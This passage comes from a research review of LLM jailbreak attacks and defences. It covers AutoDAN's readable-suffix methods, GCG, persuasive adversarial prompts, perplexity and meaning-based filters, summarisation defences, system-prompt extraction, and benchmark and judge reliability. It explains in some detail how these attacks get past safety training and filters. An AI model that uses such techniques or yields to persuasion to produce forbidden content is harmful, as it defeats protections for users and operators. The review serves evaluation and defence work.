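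They also tested each prompt on the next 20 requests in the list, for which it had not been developed. On Vicuna, AutoDAN succeeded in 81% of these cases and GCG in 31%. This comparison puts GCG at a disadvantage because each suffix came from a search on a single request. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, also on Vicuna, GCG suffixes developed on one request succeeded on 44% of new requests, while suffixes developed on 25 requests succeeded on 96%. Readable prompts generalise better when the search uses few requests, but this advantage can disappear when it uses more.

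AutoDAN's success against closed models varied sharply. Against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, AutoDAN prompts developed on Llama-2 succeeded on 66% of requests and those developed on Vicuna on 71%, compared with 17% and 7% for GCG. Against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, AutoDAN succeeded on four of the 520 requests, or less than 1%. OpenAI's patches against DAN prompts may also have made GPT-4 resistant to prompts derived from DAN, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Liu and colleagues present their attack mainly as a white-box test of a model's safety training and leave the newest closed models to future work.

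### The perplexity filter and paraphrasing

Liu and colleagues then put a perplexity filter in front of the three open models, with a threshold based on AdvBench's plain requests. GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 39% on Vicuna, from 98% to about 40% on Guanaco and from 45% to zero on Llama-2. The success rates of AutoDAN and the handwritten DAN prompt did not change on any model.

This filter caught a smaller share of GCG prompts than the similar one that Jain and colleagues had tested. But a stricter threshold would not have helped much against AutoDAN. Its prompts have a perplexity of around 40 to 50, compared with 23 for the handwritten DAN prompt. Any threshold low enough to separate the two would also block a lot of ordinary writing.

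Paraphrasing did somewhat better. On 100 requests with Vicuna, having GPT-3.5 reword each prompt cut the success rate from 97% to 6% for GCG but only to 68% for AutoDAN, whose prompts work through their meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. Retraining Vicuna to resist attacks, another defence that Jain and colleagues had tried, left both attacks' success rates above 90%.

### Writing a readable suffix token by token

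Zhu and colleagues got past the perplexity filter without using a human prototype. Their program appends tokens to the harmful request one by one, from left to right, much as a language model writes. For each position it looks for a token x with a high value of

w · log P(affirmative opening | request, suffix so far, x) + log P(x | request, suffix so far)

The first term rewards tokens that make the model more likely to agree, as in GCG. The second rewards tokens to which the model assigns high probability given the preceding text, which makes the suffix readable. The weight w sets the balance between them.

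Because the two terms are added, the program steers the text towards its goal mainly where several next words would be sensible. After "Preheat the", almost every sensible sentence continues with "oven". Other tokens have such low probabilities that the first term can rarely make up the difference, so the program writes "oven". After "Serve it with", dozens of words would be sensible, and the first term determines which one the program writes.

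Like GCG, the program uses the gradient to shortlist tokens, but Zhu and colleagues also consider readability at this stage. With the gradient alone, the shortlist contained hardly any readable tokens to choose from.

Writing from left to right also avoids a problem with the fluent version of GCG that Jain and colleagues had tried. That version revised a suffix of fixed length, and changing an early word in a sentence can make the words after it no longer fit. The new program finishes each token before starting the next.

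The program developed a universal suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and then applied it to 25 others. With Vicuna, the suffix succeeded on 88% of the new requests, compared with 96% for GCG and 87% for a version of GCG with a perplexity term. The researchers then added a perplexity filter, with its threshold set to flag 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts. The readable suffixes still succeeded on 88% of requests, while GCG with the perplexity term fell to 21% and plain GCG to zero.

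The readable suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, whereas the median for the real user prompts was 126. They were more predictable than most of what people type. To push the attack's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts. (Perplexities from the two AutoDAN papers are not comparable. Liu and colleagues measured theirs with GPT-2, whereas Zhu and colleagues used Vicuna-13B and measured only the suffix.)

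The program produced several tricks that people use in jailbreaks, although it was given no examples of them. Some suffixes moved the request into a fictional world, a foreign language or computer code. Others added detailed instructions about format and style. Zhu and colleagues connect the changes of setting to mismatched generalisation and the detailed instructions to competing objectives, the two explanations that Wei and colleagues had proposed for failures of safety training. A search for readable text produced both kinds of suffix, which gives some support to the two explanations, though the researchers chose and sorted the examples themselves.

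Zhu and colleagues' method struggled to produce suffixes that were both effective and readable against Llama-2. The strongest setting, which developed each suffix on a single request, succeeded on 35% of new requests, but the suffixes' average perplexity rose to 769. The filter's threshold was 884, and perplexity varied so widely that some suffixes probably exceeded it. Settings that kept the text more readable succeeded on only 10% or 11% of new requests. Developing a suffix on several requests made the results worse, which Zhu and colleagues thought might be due to a fault in their implementation. They acknowledge that genetic methods such as the one by Liu and colleagues can break Llama-2 with readable prompts and that their own method could not yet do so.

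### The access each method needs

The gradient method requires full white-box access. The genetic algorithm requires less. Zhu and colleagues group it with black-box attacks because it uses no gradients, but Liu and colleagues call their own setting white-box.

The second description is closer to what an attacker would need. To score a prompt, the program needs the probability that the model assigns to one particular opening of its reply, even when the model refuses and never writes that opening. The replies alone do not include this probability. An attacker with only black-box access therefore has to run the search on an open model and hope that the prompts transfer to the target, as with GCG.

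The genetic algorithm needs a handwritten jailbreak and a separate, capable model to rewrite it, while the gradient method needs neither. The genetic algorithm's prompts stay similar to the original jailbreak, which may make them easier to patch. By changing the gradient method's target text, Zhu and colleagues also got Vicuna-7B to reveal confidential system prompts in 96% of tests, compared with 2% for a plain request.

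### Filters that read for meaning

Zhu and colleagues also tested their suffixes on Microsoft's Azure platform, a commercial service that hosted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behind an input filter and an output filter. These filters classify text by what it is about. The researchers developed the suffixes on Vicuna-7B, sent them to Azure and recorded how many prompts passed each stage.

| Share of prompts that | GCG, GPT-3.5 | Zhu's method, GPT-3.5 | GCG, GPT-4 | Zhu's method, GPT-4 |
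|---|---|---|---|---|
| passed the input filter | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.0% | 79.4% |
| also got past the model's refusals | 16.7% | 66.1% | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| also passed the output filter | 12.8% | 58.9% | 0.0% | 28.9% |

The input filter blocked 21% of the readable prompts and 10% of the gibberish ones, possibly because gibberish made the harmful request harder for the classifier to recognise. The readable prompts still succeeded more often overall because the model was far more likely to answer them. An extra perplexity filter in front of the service stopped every GCG prompt and none of the readable ones.

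Azure's filters stopped only a minority of the attacks, but the final row probably overstates how much harmful text came through. By default, Zhu and colleagues counted any answer that did not start with a stock refusal as a success. When two of them labelled 200 answers from each model by hand, they judged 57% of GPT-3.5's answers to be successful jailbreaks, while the automatic count gave 73%. For GPT-4 the figures were 10.5% and 23.5%. GPT-4's answers often began by complying with the request and then turned to something harmless. Such answers contain nothing an output filter should block, so the scoring may partly explain why the filter appeared to miss most of the GPT-4 attacks.

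Liu and colleagues did not test their prompts against a classifier of this kind. They used three defences: a perplexity filter, paraphrasing and retraining. Only the perplexity filter is a content filter, and it detects odd text. Their fitness score also has no term for detection, so if two prompts are equally likely to make the model agree, the search doesn't favour the one a classifier would miss. The harmful request stays in the prompt in plain words, where an input filter can check it, and the prompt doesn't instruct the model to disguise its answer from an output filter.

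An attacker who could query the filter during the search could add such a term, but that may not be enough. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the guard model held up well even against an evolutionary search that could test candidate prompts on it.

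## Persuasive adversarial prompts, January 2024

AutoDAN surrounds a harmful request with an elaborate setting but leaves the request in plain words. Three months after AutoDAN, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, introduced an attack that rewrites the request, keeping its aim and adding a reason to comply, such as an argument or an expert's support. They called the rewritten requests persuasive adversarial prompts, or PAPs.

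Zeng and colleagues thought earlier researchers had treated language models either as algorithms, which GCG's gibberish suffixes can break, or as instruction followers, which role-play can trick. They proposed addressing the model as a listener open to persuasion. Some users already did this. In the "grandma exploit", which a Reddit user shared, an emotional appeal got a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb.

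### Forty persuasion techniques

The attack draws on a list of 40 persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues compiled from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. They report sorting the techniques into 13 groups, though their table lists 15. Information-based techniques include logical appeal, credibility-based ones include endorsement by an expert or authority, and other groups rely on social norms, relationships, emotions or scarcity. Zeng and colleagues class nine of the techniques as unethical, including threats, false promises and rumours. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy for jailbreak detection, condenses the list into six categories.

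Each technique comes with a definition and an example of how to persuade someone to stop smoking. The plain request is "Please quit smoking." To support the same request, the logical appeal lists the diseases that smoking causes, adds that each cigarette shortens life by 11 minutes and that quitting reverses some of the damage, and presents quitting as the logical choice.

Ordinary chat models often refuse to rephrase a harmful request, so Zeng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting. For the first experiment they used only 120 examples, three for each technique, all rewrites of a single harmful request. The trained paraphraser could also rewrite other requests. It takes a request and the name of a technique and produces a prompt, which the program sends to the target model.

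GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Only a 5 counts as a success, which is stricter than the check for refusal phrases in the AutoDAN experiments. Unlike either version of AutoDAN, the attack needs only black-box access.

Zeng and colleagues informed Meta and OpenAI before publication. They released the list of techniques but withheld the trained paraphraser, and researchers have to apply for the prompts.

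### The broad scan

The first experiment tested GPT-3.5 on 14 categories of use that OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 wrote three requests for each category, and the paraphraser wrote 20 prompts for each combination of request and technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5 resisted all 42 requests in their plain form, but some of the persuasive prompts in each category succeeded.

Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the strongest techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories. These rates are per prompt, so they don't depend on repeated tries. Threats generally did poorly. Requests about fraud and illegal activity succeeded most often, while those about hate, harassment and violence succeeded less often, perhaps because developers had clearer guidelines on what to refuse in those categories.

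The best technique depended on the subject. Logical appeal worked well for unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, and appeals to negative emotions showed the opposite pattern. Zeng and colleagues concluded that blocking a few techniques would not solve the problem.

### Up to 400 attempts per request

The second experiment produced the paper's best-known result, a success rate of at least 92% on three models. Zeng and colleagues retrained the paraphraser on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the scan and tested it on 50 AdvBench requests. They compared it with GCG and with PAIR, an attack in which one language model revises prompts aimed at another.

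| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP, 3 trials | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, 3 rounds | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG, 3 trials | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PAP, 10 trials | 92% | 94% | 92% | – | – |

A "trial" here is one pass through all 40 techniques, each in a new conversation. The program stops testing a request when the judge gives a score of 5, or after ten trials. A request can therefore receive up to 400 attempts, and only one has to succeed.

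If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 400 would succeed would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. A rate of 92% would need a chance of only 0.6% per attempt. A model could therefore refuse nearly every prompt it receives and still produce the headline figure.

Real attempts are not independent, because all 400 make the same request and some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that half the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is still 1%, but 400 attempts would succeed on only half the requests. The prompts also resemble one another, since one paraphraser writes them all and uses each technique up to ten times, so if the first appeal to authority fails, the second is likely to fail too.

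Against GPT-4, the attack succeeded on 44 of the 50 requests within three trials and on 46 within ten. A few requests were evidently much harder than the rest, because if attempts were independent and all requests equally difficult, the success rate in the first three trials would imply success on practically all 50 by the tenth.

Repetition doesn't explain everything, however. In 6,000 attempts over three trials on 50 requests, neither Claude model gave an answer that scored 5. A success rate of 1% per attempt would have produced about 60. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of feedback from AI models in training may have made the difference, but they didn't test this. They also note that other researchers had jailbroken Claude with complex role-play.

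Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly gave a 5 to one harmless answer in 200, 400 harmless answers would produce at least one false success 87% of the time. The zeros for Claude suggest that the judge rarely made this mistake with clear refusals, but vague or partial answers are harder to score.

The comparison with GCG is also less reliable than it looks in the table. GCG's 16% success rate on Llama-2 is far below its rates in the earlier studies. On the closed models, GCG had to use suffixes developed on other models, so it probably had far fewer attempts on the target than PAP did.

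Zeng and colleagues also reported that more capable models may be easier to persuade, because GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 in the early trials. This is too little evidence for a trend, since the difference was one request out of 50 after three trials, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable by one request.

The paper presents persuasion as a risk from everyday users, but its main experiment used a specially trained paraphraser and hundreds of attempts. Zeng and colleagues say most people would find it hard to write such prompts at scale, and they rate the risk of a widespread attack as relatively low.

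### Persuasion and newer models

Later researchers usually allowed fewer attempts. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), a method for building safety benchmarks, runs PAP with only the five strongest techniques and one prompt for each, so its figures are not comparable with the 92%.

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) tested logical appeal alone on six open models, using 520 AdvBench requests. The technique succeeded on 31% of requests with Llama-2, 39% with Microsoft's Phi-4, 42% with Llama 3 and 72.5% with DeepSeek-R1. Without it, no more than 21% of the requests succeeded with any model.

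They also wrote prompts based on seven principles of influence by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as authority, scarcity and social proof (the tendency to do what others do). An attack on a request counted as successful if any of the seven prompts worked. Even so, the seven prompts together did worse than logical appeal alone on four of the six models. The most effective principle varied by model, with authority ranking first for Phi-4 but last for Llama 3. Many of the answers were also of little use to an attacker. On a 0-to-1 scale of how much harmful information they contained, answers to the persuasive prompts averaged 0.07 for Llama-2 and 0.08 for Llama 3.

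Ke, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, reported much higher rates, from 68% to 90% on five older models after four rounds of rewriting. But they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and their prompts drifted from the original requests over the rounds, so some of the successes may be answers to a different question.

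The largest experiment compares persuasive prompts with matched controls. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, held 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In each conversation, the researchers asked for help making a regulated substance. For every persuasive prompt, they wrote a control of similar length, tone and context that left out the principle under test.

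| Principle | Compliance, control | Compliance, persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

Across all seven principles, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. A good part of this increase came from the commitment test, which, unlike PAP, gets the model to answer an easier question in an earlier turn. The other six principles, all tested in single prompts, raised compliance from about 34% to 46%.

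Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. Persuasion could therefore change the response to a borderline request, but the experiment doesn't show whether it works on requests that a model consistently refuses. In their preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), the effect on GPT-4o mini was larger, with compliance rising from 33% to 72%. That model did no reasoning, but it was also older and the request, to insult the user, was easier, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone. In the later study, some models' reasoning mentioned the tactic, including one remark that the user was trying to butter the model up.

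Results for larger models vary by developer. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested a technique in which the user makes an excessive request, is refused and then asks for less. The technique is on Zeng and colleagues' list, but PAP puts it in a single prompt, so the model never refuses the larger request first. In Jordan's version, compliance rose from 29% to 66% for Claude Opus 5 but fell from 59% to 43% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 25% to 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

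The smaller requests in this test asked for a critical opinion about an institution, such as which one deserved a particular accusation. When Jordan used requests from public benchmarks that the models had sometimes refused, the technique produced no significant gain on any model. Other methods that spread persuasion over several turns have done much better. Jordan cites average success rates of 84% to 94% for attacks that escalate from innocuous requests to harmful ones.

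### Why persuasive prompts are hard to filter

Perplexity filters are no use against persuasive adversarial prompts, so Zeng and colleagues left them out of their tests. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam measured an average perplexity of about 27 for the logical appeals and 15,900 for GCG's prompts. A filter that looks for known jailbreaks also has little to match, because persuasive prompts follow no fixed template and contain no character like DAN.

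An input filter that classifies prompts by meaning has a harder problem, because harmless users also give reasons for their requests. In the earlier example of a service that forbids chocolate cake recipes, an attacker might pose as a cookery teacher whose pupils need to understand why their cakes collapse, and ask how cocoa, flour and heat interact. Real cookery teachers write the same thing. If an honest user and an attacker send identical messages, no filter can tell them apart from the text alone. Flagging every appeal to expertise or emotion would mostly block honest people.

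Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured how often Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 detected prompts that had succeeded against three open models. It detected 98% to 100% of the prompts with GCG suffixes, in which the harmful request is stated in plain words. It detected none of the persuasive prompts that had worked on Llama-2, 7% of those that had worked on Llama 3 and 18% for Qwen2.

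An output filter may still catch the recipe in the answer. Zeng and colleagues tested neither a guard model nor an output filter, so their 92% attack success rate reflects only the models' own resistance. The rewriting can also soften the request, so that a question about how ingredients interact may get a general explanation with no quantities, which an output filter should let through.

### Reducing the prompt to its core request

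Zeng and colleagues first tried defences from earlier research. Five methods that drop, insert or swap parts of the prompt, or have the model check its own answer, left the success rate on GPT-4 at 80% or more. Paraphrasing and retokenising, which Jain and colleagues had tested on GCG, lowered it only to 60% and 76% respectively.

Zeng and colleagues then designed three defences against persuasion. One is a system prompt telling the model that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. The other two summarise the user's message, so that the target model receives only the core request and can refuse it. GPT-4 wrote the summaries in one version. For the other, they trained GPT-3.5 on pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain requests behind them, and added harmless examples so that it wouldn't summarise harmless messages as harmful requests.

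The table gives PAP's success rate after ten trials. The last column gives GPT-4's score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of how helpful a model's answers are.

| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Retokenising | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| System prompt | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
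| Summary by trained GPT-3.5 | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The trained summariser cut the success rate on GPT-4 from 92% to 2%, or one request out of 50. But helpfulness fell from 8.97 to 6.65, probably because a summary also removes details that honest users need. For example, if someone pastes in a long letter and asks for corrections, the model can't help if it receives only "correct a letter". The system prompt barely reduced helpfulness but stopped fewer attacks.

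The 2% also comes from a test that favoured the defence. The summariser had learned to undo rewrites from the first experiment, and the attack's paraphraser had been trained on successful prompts from the same experiment. An attacker who knew about the summariser could look for prompts whose summaries sound harmless, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test such an adaptive attack.

A service could preserve the details in honest users' messages by giving the summary to an input filter and the original message to the model. A bad summary could still get an honest user's message blocked.

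### Are the models persuaded?

The defences against persuasion also worked on other attacks. With the system prompt, GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 86% to zero and PAIR's from 42% to zero. Zeng and colleagues took this as a sign that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion, and that even a gibberish suffix may be a persuasive message that a language model can understand.

These results only weakly support such a broad claim. Summarising a prompt removes a gibberish suffix whether or not the suffix is persuasive. The system prompt leaves the attack in place, so its effect is more informative, but a reminder about right and wrong could make a model more cautious in general. A fair test would compare this prompt with one that asks for caution without mentioning persuasion.

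The rival explanation is that persuasive prompts fall outside the safety-training data, the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues had described. If developers mostly train a model to refuse blunt requests, a polite request with a reason attached may look more like the harmless ones it has learned to answer. According to Jordan's review of earlier research, rephrasing a request can change whether a model refuses it, even when the content stays the same.

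Unusual wording alone doesn't explain the results of Meincke and colleagues, though. Their control prompts were similar in length, tone and context, yet the persuasive version did better in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers say they don't know the cause, but they think the most likely explanation is that models learn from human writing that people defer to experts and return favours, and that human feedback then rewards cooperative answers.

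On that account, the principles of persuasion help predict which wordings will work, but the model need not weigh reasons as a human listener does. It has learned which replies tend to follow which kinds of request, and its safety training hasn't fully overridden that. Jordan's results are also evidence against a general human-like weakness, since the same technique helped with some models and backfired with others.

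Zhao and colleagues compared a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests at two points in the input. At the end of the user's request, the activations depended mainly on whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that the chat format adds, they depended mainly on whether the model was about to refuse. To check that the two signals were separate, the researchers altered each one while asking the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Raising the harmfulness signal changed the answer from no to yes, while raising the refusal signal generally left it at no.

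The researchers then measured the harmfulness and refusal signals for three kinds of jailbreak. GCG suffixes and role-play templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high, so the model complied with a request that it still represented as harmful. Some persuasive prompts lowered the harmfulness signal itself. If jailbreaks work in these different ways, not all of them are forms of persuasion. Weiyan Shi, one of the PAP study's two supervisors, is also an author of this study.

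By contrast, the earlier *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found that a change to the model's activations derived from one kind of jailbreak also made quite different kinds less effective. Ball and colleagues suggested that successful jailbreaks share a mechanism, which is to reduce the model's perception of harm. Zhao and colleagues object that such studies measured activations at the last token of the input, where they mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. Two prompts may look alike there simply because the model is about to answer both.

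Even a lower harmfulness signal doesn't show that a model has been persuaded in the usual sense. Persuading people to do something they know is harmful is different from deceiving them about what they are doing. The persuasive prompts that lowered the signal look more like deception, and some may actually have asked for something milder.

The distinction matters for filters that read a model's activations. Zhao and colleagues built one that flags a prompt when the harmfulness signal is high. It caught 42% of the successful persuasive prompts on Llama-2, 65% on Llama 3 and 75% on Qwen2, far more than Llama Guard 3. The figure for GCG suffixes was 91% to 100%, because the suffixes leave more of the harmfulness signal intact.

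## Independent tests and stricter scoring, 2024 to 2026

The best-known success rates for AutoDAN and persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) came from the researchers who designed the attacks. Each group chose its own requests, number of attempts and scoring method. From February 2024, other researchers ran the same attacks under common conditions and often got much lower success rates.

### HarmBench

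In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups, so the published success rates could not be compared. They built a common test with 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. Of the text behaviours, 200 are standard requests like those in AdvBench, 100 come with background material such as a person's profile, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

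Each attack generates prompts, and the target model answers with up to 512 tokens. The model always picks the most probable next token, so there is little randomness in its answers. A classifier then decides whether the answer carries out the request or clearly tries to. Researchers may tune their attacks on 100 of the behaviours but must keep the other 410 for the final test.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Two of the researchers, Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, had also developed GCG, so the test was independent for AutoDAN and PAP but not for GCG. The table shows their results beside the original ones.

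| Attack and model | Original paper | HarmBench, standard requests | HarmBench, all text requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Vicuna-7B | 98% | 89.5% | 66.0% |
| AutoDAN, Llama-2-7B | 61% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| PAP, Llama-2-7B | 92% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| PAP, GPT-3.5 | 94% | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| PAP, GPT-4 | 92% | 10.8% | 16.8% |

AutoDAN remained a strong attack on models with little safety training, succeeding on 93% of standard requests with Mistral-7B and 97.5% with Zephyr-7B. It almost always failed on Llama-2, while GCG succeeded on 34.5%, which reversed AutoDAN's reported lead over GCG on that model. Meta had put Llama-2 through several rounds of manual red teaming, and handwritten jailbreaks similar to DAN worked on it only 0.1% of the time. AutoDAN starts its search from a DAN prompt, which may explain why it failed.

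On standard requests, PAP's average success rate across all models was 13.9%, lower than the 23.9% for plain requests with no attack. This may be partly because Mazeika and colleagues had to run a weaker version. Zeng and colleagues had withheld their trained paraphraser, so the open model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the prompts, using only the five best techniques. The softened requests may also have drawn milder answers, which the classifier would not count as successes.

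Mazeika and colleagues also replaced closed models with Mixtral in other attacks, and they acknowledge that this can make an attack less effective. The change may have weakened AutoDAN, since rewriting by GPT-4 had originally raised its success rate on Llama-2 from 42% to 56%.

PAP again rarely succeeded against Claude, with success rates of 0.5% for Claude 1 and 0.1% for Claude 2. But Mazeika and colleagues point out that Anthropic's API included filters they could not switch off. The zeros that Zeng and colleagues had reported for Claude may therefore also reflect filters as well as the model's training.

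### A second comparison

In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nine attacks, including AutoDAN but not PAP, on 60 requests. AutoDAN succeeded on 42 requests (70%) against Vicuna-7B and 8 (13%) against Llama-2-7B. The Llama-2 figure is higher than HarmBench's but far below the 61% originally reported. The researchers finished testing before a major update to AutoDAN's code in February 2024, so the newer version might have done better.

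In tests by Xu and colleagues, handwritten jailbreaks did better than AutoDAN on both Vicuna and Llama-2. A collection of 77 or 78 templates from the internet (the paper gives both numbers) succeeded on all 60 requests with Vicuna and 50 with Llama-2. This was partly because the collection tried more prompts, 385 per request compared with an average of 67 for AutoDAN on Llama-2. But the templates also had a higher success rate per prompt, which on Llama-2 was 3.3%, compared with 1.4% for AutoDAN.

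### System prompts, attempts and requests

Liu and colleagues had tested AutoDAN on Llama-2 without a system prompt, which made the attack easier. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark called Bag of Tricks, in which system prompts significantly affected how well models resisted jailbreaks. The markers that the chat format puts around a message can also matter. When Xu and colleagues left out the marker that closes the user's turn, the share of template prompts that worked on Llama-2 rose from 3.3% to 13.9%. The later tests also changed the requests and the scoring, so it is hard to say how much of AutoDAN's decline is due to the system prompt.

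For PAP, the number of attempts may explain most of the gap on Llama-2. Zeng and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of up to 400 prompts worked, whereas HarmBench reports the share of prompts that worked. If the prompts were independent, a 0.6% chance of success per prompt would produce the 92% rate Zeng and colleagues found, and HarmBench's figure is 0.7%. The two results could therefore reflect nearly the same weakness, although the studies used different paraphrasers and the match is partly luck.

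Limiting the length of a search has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues stopped most automated attacks after 75 steps per request. They allowed GCG 500 steps on Llama-2 because a trial had shown that it would otherwise fail on most requests. With the higher limit, GCG needed an average of 204 steps to succeed on a request.

Scores also depend on which requests are tested. Liu and colleagues used 520 AdvBench requests, but Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench. Twenty-four of the 520 requests ask how to make a bomb, so an attack that works on a common topic scores many times. Some of the requests are also fairly harmless in practice because their answers are easy to find. One of the HarmBench researchers looked up 20 of them on Google and found answers to half.

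Xu and colleagues used ten requests from each of six categories. AutoDAN succeeded on eight of the 60 requests (13%) against Llama-2, and six of those eight were about fraud and deception. None of the 30 requests about illegal activity, adult content or other harmful content succeeded. A test made up only of the fraud requests would have given AutoDAN a success rate of 60%.

### Refusal phrases and judge models

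Many early studies, including the main AutoDAN experiments, counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. If an attacker asked for a forbidden cake recipe, an irrelevant answer about the history of the cocoa trade would count as a success. A full recipe that began "I'm sorry your last cake sank" would be scored as a refusal because it contains "I'm sorry".

Mazeika and colleagues tested how common such mistakes are. They compared the judgments of several scoring methods with human judgments on about 600 answers, then gave each method random harmless paragraphs, none of which should count as a successful attack.

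| Scoring method | Agreement with people | Harmless paragraphs scored correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 70% | 28% |
| Llama Guard | 67% | 99% |
| GPT-4 as judge model | 88% | 100% |
| HarmBench classifier | 93% | 98% |

The refusal list counted 72% of the harmless paragraphs as successful jailbreaks. Scores based on refusal phrases also depend on where the researchers cut off the answer, since a longer answer is more likely to contain one. In HarmBench's experiments, the length of the answers changed success rates by up to 30%. Xu and colleagues also found refusal phrases unreliable, with 78% of their sample classified correctly, compared with 87% for GPT-4 and 92% for a small classifier they had trained on such answers.

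Scoring by refusal phrases can also make an attack look too weak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which PAP scored zero on every model with AdvBench's refusal phrases, but up to 43% on GPT models with a different judge. It also cites one in which changing the judge reversed which of two models looked more vulnerable. A jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge model.

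Scoring answers with a judge model instead of a list of refusal phrases can still produce errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared the HarmBench classifier and three general chat models with human verdicts on 596 answers. It measured precision, the share of answers marked as harmful that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. The chat models had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

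With these figures, if an attack succeeded on 50 of 100 requests, the classifier would detect about 49 of the successes and wrongly count about 10 failures as successes, for a reported rate of 58%. The chat model with the lowest recall would detect only 3 of the successes, for a reported rate of 3% or 4%.

The chat models' verdicts were also easy to change. Harmless text placed around a harmful answer changed them in 57% to 100% of cases, and a single refusal sentence at the start changed them in 39% to 88%. A jailbroken model that apologises before it complies could therefore be scored as safe.

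High agreement with people can also be misleading. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, Llama Guard's verdicts matched human verdicts on 77% of DeepSeek-7B's answers. But two judges will often agree by chance if most answers belong to one class. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.145, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. When the researchers tried two more judges, the attack success rates for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B varied by about 30% depending on the judge.

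### StrongREJECT and the quality of the answer

An answer can be on topic and still be useless to an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published jailbreak of GPT-4 that translated a forbidden request into Scots Gaelic. The original paper had printed only the start of the answer, which looked like real instructions. The full answers Souly and colleagues obtained covered planning the device, gathering materials and testing the result, but nothing in them was specific enough to act on.

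Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests with answers that a person could check. A judge model decides whether the target model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is on scales from 1 to 5. The program converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so any refusal scores zero. A cake recipe that sounds plausible (rated 4, rescaled to 0.75) but gives few quantities (rated 2, rescaled to 0.25) scores 0.5, the average of the two.

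Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating for each. On the same scale from 0 to 1, checking for refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while the StrongREJECT and HarmBench scorers were both only about 0.01 too high. Those two scorers were built separately, so their agreement strengthens the case against checking for refusal phrases. That method also tended to rank the less effective jailbreaks higher when the target was GPT-3.5.

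HarmBench tests whether an attack can overcome a model's safety training, so it counts faulty code as a success if the model was clearly trying to write what the attacker wanted. StrongREJECT also measures how useful the response is to the attacker, which is closer to what a filter's operator needs to know.

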